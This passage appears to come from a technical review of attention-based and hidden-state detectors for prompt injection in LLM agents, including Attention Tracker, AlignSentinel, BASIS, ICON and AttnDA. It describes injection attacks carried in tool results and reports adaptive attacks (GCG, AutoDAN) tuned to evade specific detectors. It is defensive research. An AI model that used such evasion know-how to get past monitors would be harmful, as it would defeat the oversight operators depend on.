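| k = 3 | about 20 | 0.985 |
| k = 4 | about 3 | 0.986 |
| k = 5 | about 1 | 0.869 |

The detector performed best using only 0.3% of the model's heads. The AUROC was similar at k = 3 and k = 4 but dropped sharply at k = 5, which left roughly one head. A detector that relies on so few heads could be fragile if one of them behaves differently on a new kind of input.

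The deepset result is less realistic than it looks. That dataset contains no instructions for the model to be distracted from, so Hung and colleagues added one that told the model to say a meaningless string. This closely resembles the instruction they had used to choose the heads. With the smallest model, it gave the reported AUROC of 0.979. The detector still worked well when they tried 13 other instructions with that model, but the AUROC was lower with all 13, ranging from 0.893 to 0.972.

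The released code also had a bug that misplaced the boundary between instruction and data for some models. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* fixed the bug and still found an average AUROC of 0.97 on the deepset data, though the results of its later tests on agents were much worse.

Hung and colleagues describe Attention Tracker as training-free because it leaves the model unchanged and uses no existing attack dataset. But it needs labeled examples to choose the heads, and an operator would need more of them to set a sensible threshold. It also needs the model's attention weights, which companies with closed models don't normally share with outsiders.

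### How AlignSentinel separates harmless instructions from conflicting ones

Many tool results contain instructions that the user would want the agent to consider. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, give the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which returns suggestions such as simplifying complex sentences. A detector that treats any instruction in a tool result as an attack would wrongly flag these suggestions.

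AlignSentinel therefore sorts inputs into three classes by comparing each one with a higher-priority instruction. It compares a tool result with the user's request, and a user's message with the developer's system prompt. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the user asks a shopping agent about current promotions on fashion items.

| Class | What the tool result contains |
|---|---|
| Non-instruction | Details of a discount |
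| Aligned instruction | The same details, with advice to check product pages for discount codes |
| Misaligned instruction | The same details, with a request to reveal what other people nearby have put on their wishlists |

Only the third class should raise an alarm.

Attention Tracker uses attention from the last token alone, but AlignSentinel uses attention from every token of the tool result to every token of the user's request. If the result has 200 tokens and the request has 20, there are 4,000 pairs. Each pair has one attention weight per head, so a model with 1,024 heads gives about four million weights. AlignSentinel has to reduce these to one prediction, and Jia and colleagues tried two ways to do this.

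The simpler version, Avg-first, averages the weights over all pairs, which leaves one number per head. A small neural network then turns these numbers into a probability for each class. The second version, Enc-first, passes each pair's weights through part of the network before averaging.

The order matters because averaging first can hide an unusual pair. Suppose a head's weights on four pairs are 0.1 each in one input, and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 in another. Both sets average 0.1, so Avg-first can't distinguish the two inputs using this head. If the network first subtracts 0.2 from each weight and replaces negative results with zero, the average is 0 for the first input and 0.05 for the second. A real network learns its own version of this step from training data.

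### AlignSentinel's results

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a benchmark covering eight domains, such as coding and shopping, with ten agents in each. They trained a detector for each domain on eight of its agents and tested it on the other two. When Qwen3-8B processed the inputs, both versions of the detector had false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1% on injected tool results in every domain. In most of the remaining mistakes, the detector confused aligned instructions with plain information, which does not harm security.

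On the same tool results, Attention Tracker missed 1% to 49% of attacks, depending on the domain, and raised false alarms on 1% to 15% of harmless inputs. The comparison favors AlignSentinel because it was trained on thousands of examples in the same domain, while Attention Tracker's heads were chosen using the usual simple sentences.

Separating the harmless inputs into two classes seems to help only a little. When Jia and colleagues trained Avg-first to distinguish only misaligned inputs from everything else, its false-positive rate on tool results was at most 4%, versus at most 1% for the three-class version. The two versions performed nearly the same on attacks in user messages. The two-class version was also trained on aligned instructions labeled as harmless, which may matter more than giving them their own class.

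It is also unclear how much the benchmark tests a detector's ability to recognize instructions that conflict with the user's request. Jia and colleagues trained an ordinary text classifier on the same examples and showed it the tool result without the request. In four of the eight domains, both of its error rates on tool results rounded to zero, so the misaligned instructions there must have been recognizable from their wording. Sentences that are harmless for one request and malicious for another are harder to classify. AlignSentinel has the information it would need to classify them, but the results don't show that it uses that information.

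The detectors worked fairly well on data they were not trained on. On Open-Prompt-Injection, Avg-first missed no attacks but raised false alarms on 3% of harmless inputs with Qwen3-8B, 9% with Mistral-7B and 15% with Llama-3.1-8B. Enc-first reduced the false alarm rates to 0%, 2% and 6%, while missing at most 5% of the attacks.

Jia and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, using a program that revised each injection to fool both the model and the detector. The share of attacks the detector missed rose from 0% to 5–8%. The attack success rate without the detector fell from 41–49% to 17–20%, so fooling the detector made the injections less effective. But the program made only 50 revisions to each injection, and a more persistent attacker might balance the two aims better.

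### BASIS and the question of compromise

Both detectors would reject an injection even if the model was going to ignore it, and they would reject the user's legitimate task along with it. Anyone able to put an obvious injection in an agent's inbox could therefore stop the agent from summarizing the user's email.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, try to reject only the injections that would succeed. For each head, they take the attention from the last token of the input and compute what they call the attention competition ratio:

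ρ = attention on instruction / (attention on instruction + attention on data)

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Otherwise, the ratio is the same share that Attention Tracker's code uses, so the first two inputs in the earlier table would have ratios of 0.60 and 0.20. BASIS keeps the ratio for every head and passes them all to two probes. Each probe multiplies the ratios by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum to a probability.

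The first probe estimates whether an injection is present and is trained on both clean inputs and attacks. The second estimates whether the model will be compromised. To train it, Qin and colleagues ran the model on a set of attacks, recorded which ones it followed, and used only those attacks as examples. Once trained, both probes need only the attention weights from the model's normal processing of the input.

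BASIS rejects an input only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds. The table shows some possible cases, with both thresholds at 0.5.

| Probability of presence | Probability of compromise | Decision | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.70 | Pass | No injection, so the second number means little |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | Pass | Injection that the model should resist |
| 0.98 | 0.85 | Reject | Injection that the model should follow |

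The first row shows why the compromise probe doesn't work alone. It wasn't trained on clean inputs, so it could wrongly give one a high score. The presence probe isn't enough either. When Qin and colleagues used its score to predict which attacks would succeed, the AUROC was 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the compromise probe.

However, a single probe can do nearly as well if it is trained on all the inputs, with successful attacks in one class and everything else in the other. Its AUROC for predicting success was 0.949. It rejected 18.7% of the attacks that the model would have resisted, compared with 18.4% for the pair of probes. The two-probe design adds very little accuracy, but it makes it easier to see why BASIS rejected an input.

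The two probes also rely on different heads. For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe typically uses about 10 heads, and the compromise probe uses between 100 and 300. The difference is partly because training penalized the presence probe much more heavily for using many heads. But the presence probe kept a perfect AUROC under that penalty, while the compromise probe gradually got worse as its own penalty increased. This suggests that predicting compromise requires information from more of the model.

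In a separate comparison, Qin and colleagues replaced the ratio with other measures, including raw attention to the instruction, and the results barely changed. The difference between Attention Tracker's formula and its code may therefore matter little for a probe that learns a weight for every head, though it could still matter for a detector with one fixed threshold.

### How well BASIS predicts compromise

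Qin and colleagues tested six open models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on sentiment classification, translation, summarization and reading comprehension. Each injection told the model to output a fixed string instead of doing the task, so it was easy to check whether the attack had worked. They also wrote six versions of the developer's instructions for each task, with increasing protection against injection.

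BASIS and Attention Tracker both detected whether an input contained an injection with an average AUROC of 1.000 on every model. This was an easy test, because the clean inputs contained no competing instructions and the attacks appended theirs to the ordinary data. A perfect AUROC doesn't guarantee a good threshold. On sentiment classification with Mistral-Nemo, Attention Tracker missed 10.8% of the injections at the threshold the researchers had selected.

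Predicting compromise was harder. The table shows BASIS's results for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with 500 attacks against each version of the instructions.

| Protection added to the instructions | Attacks that succeed without BASIS | Attacks that succeed despite BASIS | Resisted attacks that BASIS rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 1.6% | 12.4% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 53.0% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
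| Tags around the data | 8.6% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| A label where the answer should begin | 10.0% | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| A reminder of the task after the data | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| A warning to ignore instructions in the data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each row includes the protections above it. Attention Tracker rejected every attack in this test, including those the model would have resisted. BASIS let most of those through and stopped most of the others.

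The rates in the third column are low partly because the model itself resisted attacks. With tags around the data, only 43 of the 500 attacks would have succeeded without BASIS, and BASIS missed 9 of those, or about a fifth. In the last two rows, the model resisted every attack on its own, so BASIS could at best avoid interfering.

BASIS did worse on translation. With Qwen3-32B and the strongest instructions, 38% of attacks would have succeeded without it. BASIS reduced this to 10%, but also rejected 38.4% of the attacks that the model would have resisted. A translation model has to process every sentence it is given, including an injected command, which may make compliance harder to predict from attention.

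Qin and colleagues also use the compromise probe to rate instructions before a developer deploys them. They average its predictions over many attacks and subtract the result from 1. Across 144 combinations of model, task and instructions, this rating had a rank correlation of −0.99 with the attack success rate. The correlation confirms that the probe's average predictions are accurate on familiar attacks. But the rating has limited practical use, because training the probe already requires running the model on attacks and recording the outcomes. The developer could count the successes instead.

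### BASIS under adaptive attack

BASIS requires both probes to fire, which makes it less disruptive but lets an attacker evade it by lowering either score below its threshold. Qin and colleagues tested both approaches with two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN. These methods had access to the probes' scores, which an ordinary attacker would not have. All the tests used Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with the fourth version of the instructions.

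| Attack | Number of attacks | Succeed without BASIS | Succeed despite BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adaptive | 500 | 10% | 0.6% |
| GCG, aimed at the compromise probe | 50 | 90% | 24% |
| AutoDAN, aimed at the compromise probe | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| GCG, aimed at the presence probe | 50 | 100% | 0% |
| AutoDAN, aimed at the presence probe | 50 | 98% | 0% |

(The first row differs slightly from the earlier result for the same instructions, where 1.2% of attacks got through.)

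GCG attacks on the compromise probe raised the success rate from 0.6% to 24%. This was partly because the injections became far more effective against the model itself, and partly because BASIS caught a smaller share of the successful ones, 73.3% instead of 94%. The 24% comes from 12 successes in 50 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of 14% to 37%. The 0% results are also uncertain, since no successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The presence probe held up better in these tests, but an attacker who can get past the compromise probe doesn't need to fool the presence probe.

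## Is concentrated attention itself a warning sign?

Concentrated attention alone is not a warning sign, because language models often concentrate their attention on a few tokens for reasons unrelated to an attack. High attention is more useful for finding injected text when a defender already knows that an output is bad, or gives the model a different task when it reads the text.

Attention Tracker's focus score measures whether attention has shifted away from the trusted instruction. Other methods measure whether attention is concentrated on a few tokens, wherever they are. Kurtosis, which helped to identify receiver heads, is one such measure. Either can happen without the other, since a long email can draw attention away from the instruction without concentrating it, and a model can concentrate its attention on a single word of the instruction.

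### Attention sinks

Many attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of the input, whatever that token is. A token like this is called an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks by the mismatch between how much attention they receive and how little they contribute to the task. A head's attention weights alone therefore can't show whether a token is a sink or an important word.

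Sinks arise partly because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that no sinks appeared in models of up to a billion parameters built without this constraint.

Sinks also occur later in the text. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) found them at full stops, colons and line breaks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025), which studied 11 model families, reports weaker ones, mainly in the middle layers. Any email contains punctuation and line breaks, so a detector that responded to every peak in attention would raise many false alarms. Sinks may also be of some use to the model. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that they hold information about the whole input and that this information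 affects the output.

### Attention collapse

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ICON*, argue that a successful injection makes a model concentrate on a small part of the injected text, whereas ordinary agent work draws on the whole history of the task. They call this concentration attention collapse. To measure it, they compute the entropy of a head's attention for each token of the model's response:

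E = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + … + a_N log a_N) / log N

Here a₁ to a_N are the weights on the N tokens of the input. E is 1 when all the tokens get equal attention and 0 when one token gets all of it. The head's focus intensity score is 1 minus the average of E over the response. Unlike the similarly named focus score, it does not treat the trusted instruction differently from the rest of the input. The table shows made-up cases with 100 input tokens.

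| How the tokens share the attention | Focus intensity |
|---|---|
| Every token gets 1% | 0 |
| The first token, a sink, gets 90% | 0.83 |
| One word of an injection gets 90% | 0.83 |
| An account number the user asked for gets 90% | 0.83 |
| Twenty words of an injection get 4.5% each | 0.25 |

In the last four rows, the other tokens share the remaining 10% equally. The score is the same whether attention concentrates on a sink, an injected word or a fact the task needs. If a head's attention moved from the first token to a whole injected sentence, the score would fall.

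In ICON, Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the score to choose a few layers, then train a small neural network on the heads in those layers, rather than just raising an alarm when the score is high. For each head, the network receives the minimum, average and standard deviation of E over the response, so with four layers of 32 heads it receives 384 numbers. Training used 255 examples and took less than two minutes. Because the network receives separate numbers for each head, it could learn to allow for heads that always attend to a sink. The researchers state that their processing isolates the usual sink pattern, but they report no separate test of this.

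After an alarm, ICON adjusts the attention so that the agent can continue its task. In the heads it treats as abnormal, it multiplies the largest weights by a factor below 1, which shifts attention to the other tokens. For example, if four tokens have weights of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, cutting the first to a tenth and rescaling the weights to sum to 100% gives 13%, 43%, 22% and 22%. ICON selects weights by size, not by where the text came from, so it could also weaken attention to a sink or to a fact the agent needs.

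The table shows the average results over three kinds of attack. With no attack, the Qwen agent completed 69.8% of its tasks and the Llama agent 34.5%.

| Defense | Qwen3-8B: attacks that succeed | Qwen3-8B: tasks completed | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeed | Llama-3.1-8B: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 43.1% | 35.7% | 20.7% |
| Repeating the instructions | 16.8% | 51.0% | 21.3% | 28.1% |
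| Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model | 0.2% | 43.2% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| ICON | 0.4% | 53.8% | 0.3% | 29.7% |

ICON stopped nearly all the attacks, and agents completed more tasks with it than with Qwen3Guard, which ends the task when it detects an attack. The average gain in completed tasks over Qwen3Guard was 25% for Qwen, 42% for Llama and 49% for a Mistral model, all below the paper's headline figure of over 50%. The gain exceeded 50% for agents that read images, where the comparison was with Gemini. Simply repeating the instructions brought the completion rate within three percentage points of ICON's but let many more attacks through.

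ICON also detected 97% to 98% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 80% to 85% of those in InjecAgent, though it was not trained on either benchmark.

These results don't show how ICON treats harmless text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and no completion rate for agents running ICON without an attack. This matters because a detector that raised an alarm on every run would catch 100% of attacks. The completion rates are indirectly reassuring, since Llama with ICON completed nearly as many tasks under attack as it did with no attack and no ICON. Qwen's larger shortfall could come from the attack, the correction or both.

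The strongest attacks in these tests, which the researchers call adaptive, succeeded about 1% of the time. But the attacker could not see inside the model, and the paper reports no attack aimed at ICON's own scores.

There is also little evidence that injections work by causing collapse. The paper illustrates collapse with one head number across four layers of Qwen3-8B. The trained network doesn't establish that injections work this way either, because it could be using heads whose attention becomes less concentrated. A model can also attend to an injection without following it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested injections aimed at agents' long-term memory and found that gpt-oss-20b gave the injected text a noticeable share of its attention but never complied.

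### Attention as a graph

*Spectral Guardrails* uses a different measure, based on how well attention connects the tokens to one another. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026), a separate study of faulty tool calls, describes how to turn attention into a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each token is a point, and the strength of the link between two tokens is the average of the attention weights in the two directions. Averaging over the heads in a layer gives one graph per layer.

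Algebraic connectivity measures how hard it is to split such a graph in two. Each token i is assigned a number xᵢ, so that the numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. The algebraic connectivity is the smallest possible sum of wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links, where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between tokens i and j.

Suppose a link of strength 1 joins two tokens from an instruction, and another joins two tokens from an email. A link of strength w also joins each instruction token to a different email token. If each instruction token gets ½ and each email token gets −½, only the links between the pairs add to the total, which is 2w. For w up to 1, no other choice gives a smaller total, so the connectivity is 2w. It is 2 when w is 1, 0.2 when w is 0.1, and 0 when w is 0 and the graph is in two pieces.

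Attention can be concentrated without the graph having low connectivity. For example, if every token gave most of its attention to the first one, that token (the attention sink) would still connect the graph.

*Spectral Guardrails* claims to prove that an injection can't succeed while the attention graph stays healthy, so a successful one must make the graph's connectivity collapse. Such a proof needs definitions of "successful" and "healthy", and an assumption linking attention to behavior, since attention weights alone don't determine the output. The conclusion depends on these definitions and this assumption, but the abstract doesn't state them.

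Low connectivity need not indicate an injection, even if every successful injection lowers connectivity. *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) provides a counterexample from Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. In one early layer, average connectivity was 0.90 for active-voice sentences and 0.14 for passive ones. Attention was also more concentrated for the passive sentences, with an entropy of 0.25 compared with 1.13 for the active ones. A detector that treated either change as a sign of attack could flag a sentence just because it was in the passive voice.

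Similar graph measures also respond to ordinary mistakes. Noël used them to distinguish faulty tool calls from valid ones, with no attacker involved, and got an AUROC of 0.90 for Mistral 7B. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) applies them to valid and invalid mathematical reasoning. An alarm based on these measures might therefore mean only that the agent has made a mistake.

The threshold for raising an alarm also matters. One of Noël's measures caught 213 of 217 faulty calls by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were faulty, compared with 21.7% of all calls. These figures imply that it also flagged about 88% of the valid calls.

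*Spectral Guardrails* reports an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.99 for detecting injections across seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. The detector combines several graph measures from different layers, so the result does not test connectivity alone. On the benchmark where wording was least useful for identifying injections, the detector scored 0.965, compared with 0.951 for a classifier that uses only word frequencies. It also beat DeBERTa-v3, a neural text classifier, on two of three benchmarks.

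The graph detector only narrowly outperformed word frequencies, which suggests that wording revealed most of the attacks. The detector doesn't read the text directly, but attention weights depend on the text, so it may be detecting some of the same clues. The work also defines prompt injection as an attack in the user's message, so the results may not carry over to injections in tool results.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

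High attention is more useful for finding the text that caused an output already known to be bad. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this in five steps.

1. They divide the input text into passages of 100 words.
2. They draw a random 40% of the passages and run an open model on them, followed by the bad output.
3. For each token in the passages, they average the attention it receives from the output, over all heads and layers.
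4. They score each passage by the average of its five highest tokens.
5. They repeat this with 30 random samples, average the scores and report the top passages, usually five.

The fourth step uses attention sinks, the few tokens, such as full stops, where Wang, Geng and colleagues noticed that attention within a passage collects. They suspect that the model gathers information about the sentence at these tokens. If they are right, a sink at the end of an injected sentence would be a useful clue.

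The random samples concern attention that is spread out. When several passages push the model towards the same output, they split its attention. If an attention head cannot distinguish between m tokens, each gets at most 1/m of its attention. An attack can therefore succeed without producing a sharp peak in attention.

On three sets of long documents, 96% to 99% of the passages AttnTrace reported contained injected text, compared with 72% to 81% for a plain average of the attention weights. AttnTrace found 78% to 85% of all the injected passages. This is close to the maximum possible, because it reported only five passages per document and the figures imply that each document had about six injected ones. In another test with six kinds of attack, removing the reported passages reduced the attack success rate from 57%–86% to 1%–3%.

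A simpler method also found these injections without examining attention. It measures how likely the model is to produce the output when it sees only one passage. Between 94% and 98% of the passages it reported were correctly identified, and it took 4 to 5 seconds, compared with 19 to 44 for AttnTrace. AttnTrace had a clearer advantage when the planted text contained false information rather than instructions.

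AttnTrace also worked well against adaptive attacks. In one group of tests, it identified the injected text every time, and removing that text cut the attack success rate from as high as 98% to 2%, the same as with no attack. Another type of attack was harder to trace, with AttnTrace finding 77% to 87% of the injected passages, depending on the dataset.

AttnTrace always reports some passages, even when the output is fine, so it can't show whether an attack has happened. Wang, Geng and colleagues passed its top three passages to Attention Tracker. The false-alarm rate on clean documents fell from 13% to 6%, and the share of basic attacks that Attention Tracker missed fell from 64% to 21%.

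### Removing text that acts as an instruction

A fact that the user's task requires can attract as much attention as an injection. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by giving a smaller model a different task. Before the main model sees a document, the smaller model reads it with a prompt telling it to follow any instructions inside. PISanitizer then removes the text that gets high attention from the first token of the smaller model's response. The smaller model's task isn't to answer the user's question, so the fact needed for the answer shouldn't attract especially high attention.

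For each token, PISanitizer averages the attention over the heads in each layer and takes the highest of these averages. It smooths these values across neighboring tokens, groups nearby peaks, and removes the strongest group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats the process up to five times. The smoothing should reduce the effect of sinks, which are often isolated tokens. The first token of the input, usually the strongest sink, is outside the document, so PISanitizer can't remove it as an injection.

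Geng and colleagues tested whether the smaller model's task matters by giving it the user's real question instead of the special prompt. On clean documents, the main model's question-answering score fell from 0.59 to 0.42 because PISanitizer had removed text the main model needed. With the special prompt, the score stayed at 0.59. This is direct evidence that necessary facts can draw enough attention to look like an attack.

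Across six datasets, PISanitizer removed an average of less than one token per clean document. When a document contained an injection, PISanitizer removed 90% of the injected tokens, and 80% of the tokens it removed were injected. Attention Tracker raised a false alarm on every clean document in these datasets. The much lower false-alarm rate in the AttnTrace test may be partly due to its threshold, which the researchers had set using similar attacks.

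Six adaptive attacks succeeded 35% to 82% of the time with no defense and 0% to 4% of the time with PISanitizer. With 100 cases per attack, a 4% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

However, this approach also removes legitimate instructions from tool results. In AgentDojo with no attacks, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 82% of its tasks without PISanitizer and 71% with it. Geng and colleagues examined 13 cases where PISanitizer had interfered, and in 11 it had removed an instruction that the task required, such as an instruction on a bill to pay into a certain account. They suggest having a person approve sensitive actions such as payments, since it can be hard to tell whether the account is legitimate without further information.

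## Do attention-based detectors work on tool-using agents?

The published version of Attention Tracker works poorly on tool-using agents. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested it on five small open models from 2023 and 2024. Its average AUROC was 0.97 on deepset's single-turn prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo, not far above guessing. A related detector that they trained on AgentDojo reached 0.94. The agents' attention weights therefore seem to contain a usable signal that Attention Tracker mostly misses.

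### Long tool results

For each AgentDojo task, Kawasaki and Lee measured attention at the step where the model processes the tool result that may contain an injection. They treated the user's request as the instruction and the tool result as the data. They chose the attention heads the same way Hung and colleagues did, using simple sentences written by GPT-4.

On AgentDojo, the detector's AUROC varied widely between models. It was 0.83 with Gemma 2 9B but averaged 0.50 across the other four. With Qwen2-1.5B it was 0.39, which means the detector usually rated a harmless input as more suspicious than an attack. The average was higher on two other benchmarks, at 0.72 on InjecAgent, which tests agents with a range of tools, and 0.89 on LLMail-Inject, a set of emails from a contest to attack a simulated email assistant.

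AgentDojo's tool results are much longer than deepset's prompts, and longer data tends to lower the focus score. Tool results also vary in length, so a long harmless one can leave less attention on the user's request than a short one with an injection. Such misrankings lower the AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the inputs and wouldn't change if every score fell by the same amount. In Kawasaki and Lee's plot for Llama-3-8B, the focus scores of harmless inputs and attacks largely overlap on AgentDojo, whereas on deepset the harmless inputs clearly score higher.

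In another test, a detector with a fixed threshold largely sorted inputs by length. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran Attention Tracker on six sets of harmless inputs. The detector raised no false alarms on the four sets of short inputs, but flagged 99% and 98% of the documents in the two long sets. With injections added, it caught every attack in the long documents but missed 53% to 100% of those in the short inputs, depending on the dataset.

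### Heads that attend more to the user's request

Choosing Attention Tracker's attention heads using AgentDojo instead of simple sentences raised its average AUROC only from 0.57 to 0.62, so the selection rule itself seems to be part of the problem. The rule keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction consistently falls during an attack, then weights them equally.

AttnDA, the detector that Kawasaki and Lee propose, keeps every head and gives each one a weight:

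w = (μ_A − μ_N) / (v_A + v_N)

Here μ_A and μ_N are the averages of the head's focus score on attacks and on harmless inputs, and v_A and v_N are the variances. The full formula also includes a small adjustment that prevents extreme weights. To check a new input, AttnDA multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds up the results. A higher total means an attack is more likely. This is a form of Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method from the 1930s.

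The table shows two made-up heads.

| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Average focus score on harmless inputs | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average focus score on attacks | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Variance in each group | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Weight | −5 | 20 |

An average harmless input gets a total of 0.60 × (−5) + 0.30 × 20 = 3, and an average attack gets 0.50 × (−5) + 0.40 × 20 = 5.5. Attention Tracker would use neither head. The first head's score falls by 0.10 during an attack, but it varies so much that the usual rule requires a drop of more than 0.80, and the second head's score rises instead of falling.

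Heads like the second one are common on AgentDojo. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of the heads attended more to the user's request when an injection was present. These heads held 27.1% of the total squared weight in AttnDA, compared with at most 3.6% on any of the other datasets. Attention Tracker discards them all, which may be one reason its AUROC for this model was only 0.44, even with heads chosen on AgentDojo, while AttnDA's was 0.88.

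It isn't clear why these heads behave this way. The model may attend back to the user's request when it encounters a competing one, but Kawasaki and Lee did not test this. This behavior doesn't seem to be true of agents in general, because it is almost absent in InjecAgent, which also uses tool results. The exact percentage is uncertain, because about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the small training set.

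### Training on the right data

AttnDA did well on AgentDojo only when it was trained on AgentDojo. The table shows the average AUROC on AgentDojo over the five models.

| Training data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| InjecAgent | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Training on another agent benchmark, InjecAgent, helped no more than training on deepset's single-turn prompts. In Qwen2, the head weights learned from AgentDojo were nearly unrelated to those learned from the other datasets, with cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.17 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Weights learned from different resamples of AgentDojo had an average similarity of 0.80 to each other.

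AttnDA transferred better when trained on AgentDojo and tested on the other three benchmarks, with an average AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, though Attention Tracker's results fall within the confidence intervals. Attacks on those benchmarks lower the focus score of nearly every head, so a detector with different weights may still detect them.

More flexible versions of the detector fit AgentDojo better but transferred worse to other benchmarks. One version also modeled how the heads in each layer vary together. For Qwen2, it raised the AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.88 to 0.98 but scored 0.26 to 0.57 on the other benchmarks, where AttnDA scored 0.81 to 0.86.

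The biggest weakness of the AgentDojo results is their small sample size. Kawasaki and Lee had only 51 samples, 25 from the banking tasks and 26 from Slack, because longer inputs did not fit in their hardware's memory. They trained on some and tested on the rest. The 95% interval for AttnDA's 0.94 runs from 0.84 to 1.00, which excludes Attention Tracker's 0.62, so the improvement is probably real. But the interval reflects only the choice of test samples, and training on a different few dozen samples might also change the result.

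*The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of hidden states (a model's internal activations), gives some independent support for training on AgentDojo. It trained a simple classifier on the hidden states behind agents' tool calls, using all four groups of AgentDojo tasks. The classifier distinguished calls that obeyed an injection from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.98 for Gemma 4 and 0.95 for gpt-oss. It did nearly as well (0.97 and 0.94) when the comparison was with calls where the agent had seen an injection and ignored it, so it was detecting more than the injection's presence. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 88% of the calls that obeyed an injection for Gemma 4 and 89% for gpt-oss.

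This classifier also worked on malicious goals that were not in its training data. But all the attacks used AgentDojo's standard template, which signs the injected instruction in the user's name, so the test is weak evidence about other kinds of injection.

### An earlier test at Google

In 2025, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Attention Tracker on attacks involving tool calls. They were studying Gemini, but running the detector on it would have required too much computing power, so they used Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. The attacks came from two automated methods and tried to make the model send private information by email. At a false-positive rate of 10%, Attention Tracker caught 87% of the attacks from one method and 69% of those from the other.

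These results are better than the AgentDojo average, perhaps partly because they were measured on Gemma 2 9B, the model on which Attention Tracker did best in Kawasaki and Lee's test.

Still, a 10% false-positive rate is far too high for a busy inbox. If one email in a thousand carried an attack, only about one alarm in 116 would be real, even at the higher detection rate. With a stricter threshold, Shi and colleagues kept false alarms fairly low, but the detector then did poorly on attacks from the second method. ShieldGemma, a separate safety classifier that reads only the text, caught most of the attacks with no false positives.

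### Five internal signals compared

For all their AUROC figures, Kawasaki and Lee counted any input with an injection as an attack, whether or not the model followed the injection. Gupta and Tembey separated the two cases, and Attention Tracker looks much better in their results, at least for attacks that succeed.

The study compared five signals on two open models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs. Another language model judged whether each response had materially carried out the injected request. By this standard, 800 attacks succeeded against Qwen and 569 against Gemma.

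Two of the signals were Attention Tracker's focus score and the role measure adapted from Ye and colleagues. The other three come from hidden states:

- PIShield, by Zou and colleagues, is a linear classifier that reads the hidden state of the input's last token at one layer. The original version learned from 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated texts of widely varying lengths. Gupta and Tembey trained theirs on 680 pairs of clean and injected inputs for each model.
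- The exposure probe, by Dong and colleagues, estimates whether an agent has just read an injection. Gupta and Tembey trained it on AgentDojo runs.
- The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic, translates hidden states into words that the model may be disposed to produce. Gupta and Tembey looked for words related to attacks, such as "fake" and "injection", and trained a classifier on the results.

The table gives the AUROC for each signal, comparing successful and failed attacks separately with the same harmless inputs.

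| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role measure | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best detector of successful attacks on both models, and PIShield was the best detector of failed ones. Successful attacks matter more to an operator because they do harm. A single AUROC for all attacks would hide the difference between the detectors. On Qwen, Attention Tracker had an overall AUROC of 0.794 and PIShield 0.793, even though Attention Tracker was much better at detecting successful attacks.

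Gupta and Tembey propose that PIShield and the Jacobian lens respond to a model recognizing an injection, while the other three respond to the injection influencing the answer. A model is more likely to resist an injection it recognizes, so subtle injections, which may be harder to recognize, may also be more likely to work. This would explain why a detector that looks for the presence of an injection can do worst on the attacks that succeed.

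This explanation doesn't fully account for the exposure probe. Like PIShield, it is a linear classifier trained to detect the presence of an injection, and both read the model's state shortly before the response. Yet the probe did better on successful attacks. One difference is that its training data came from AgentDojo runs, while PIShield's came from prompts. The kind of attack in the training data may matter as much as whether a detector learned to recognize that an injection is present or that it has compromised the agent.

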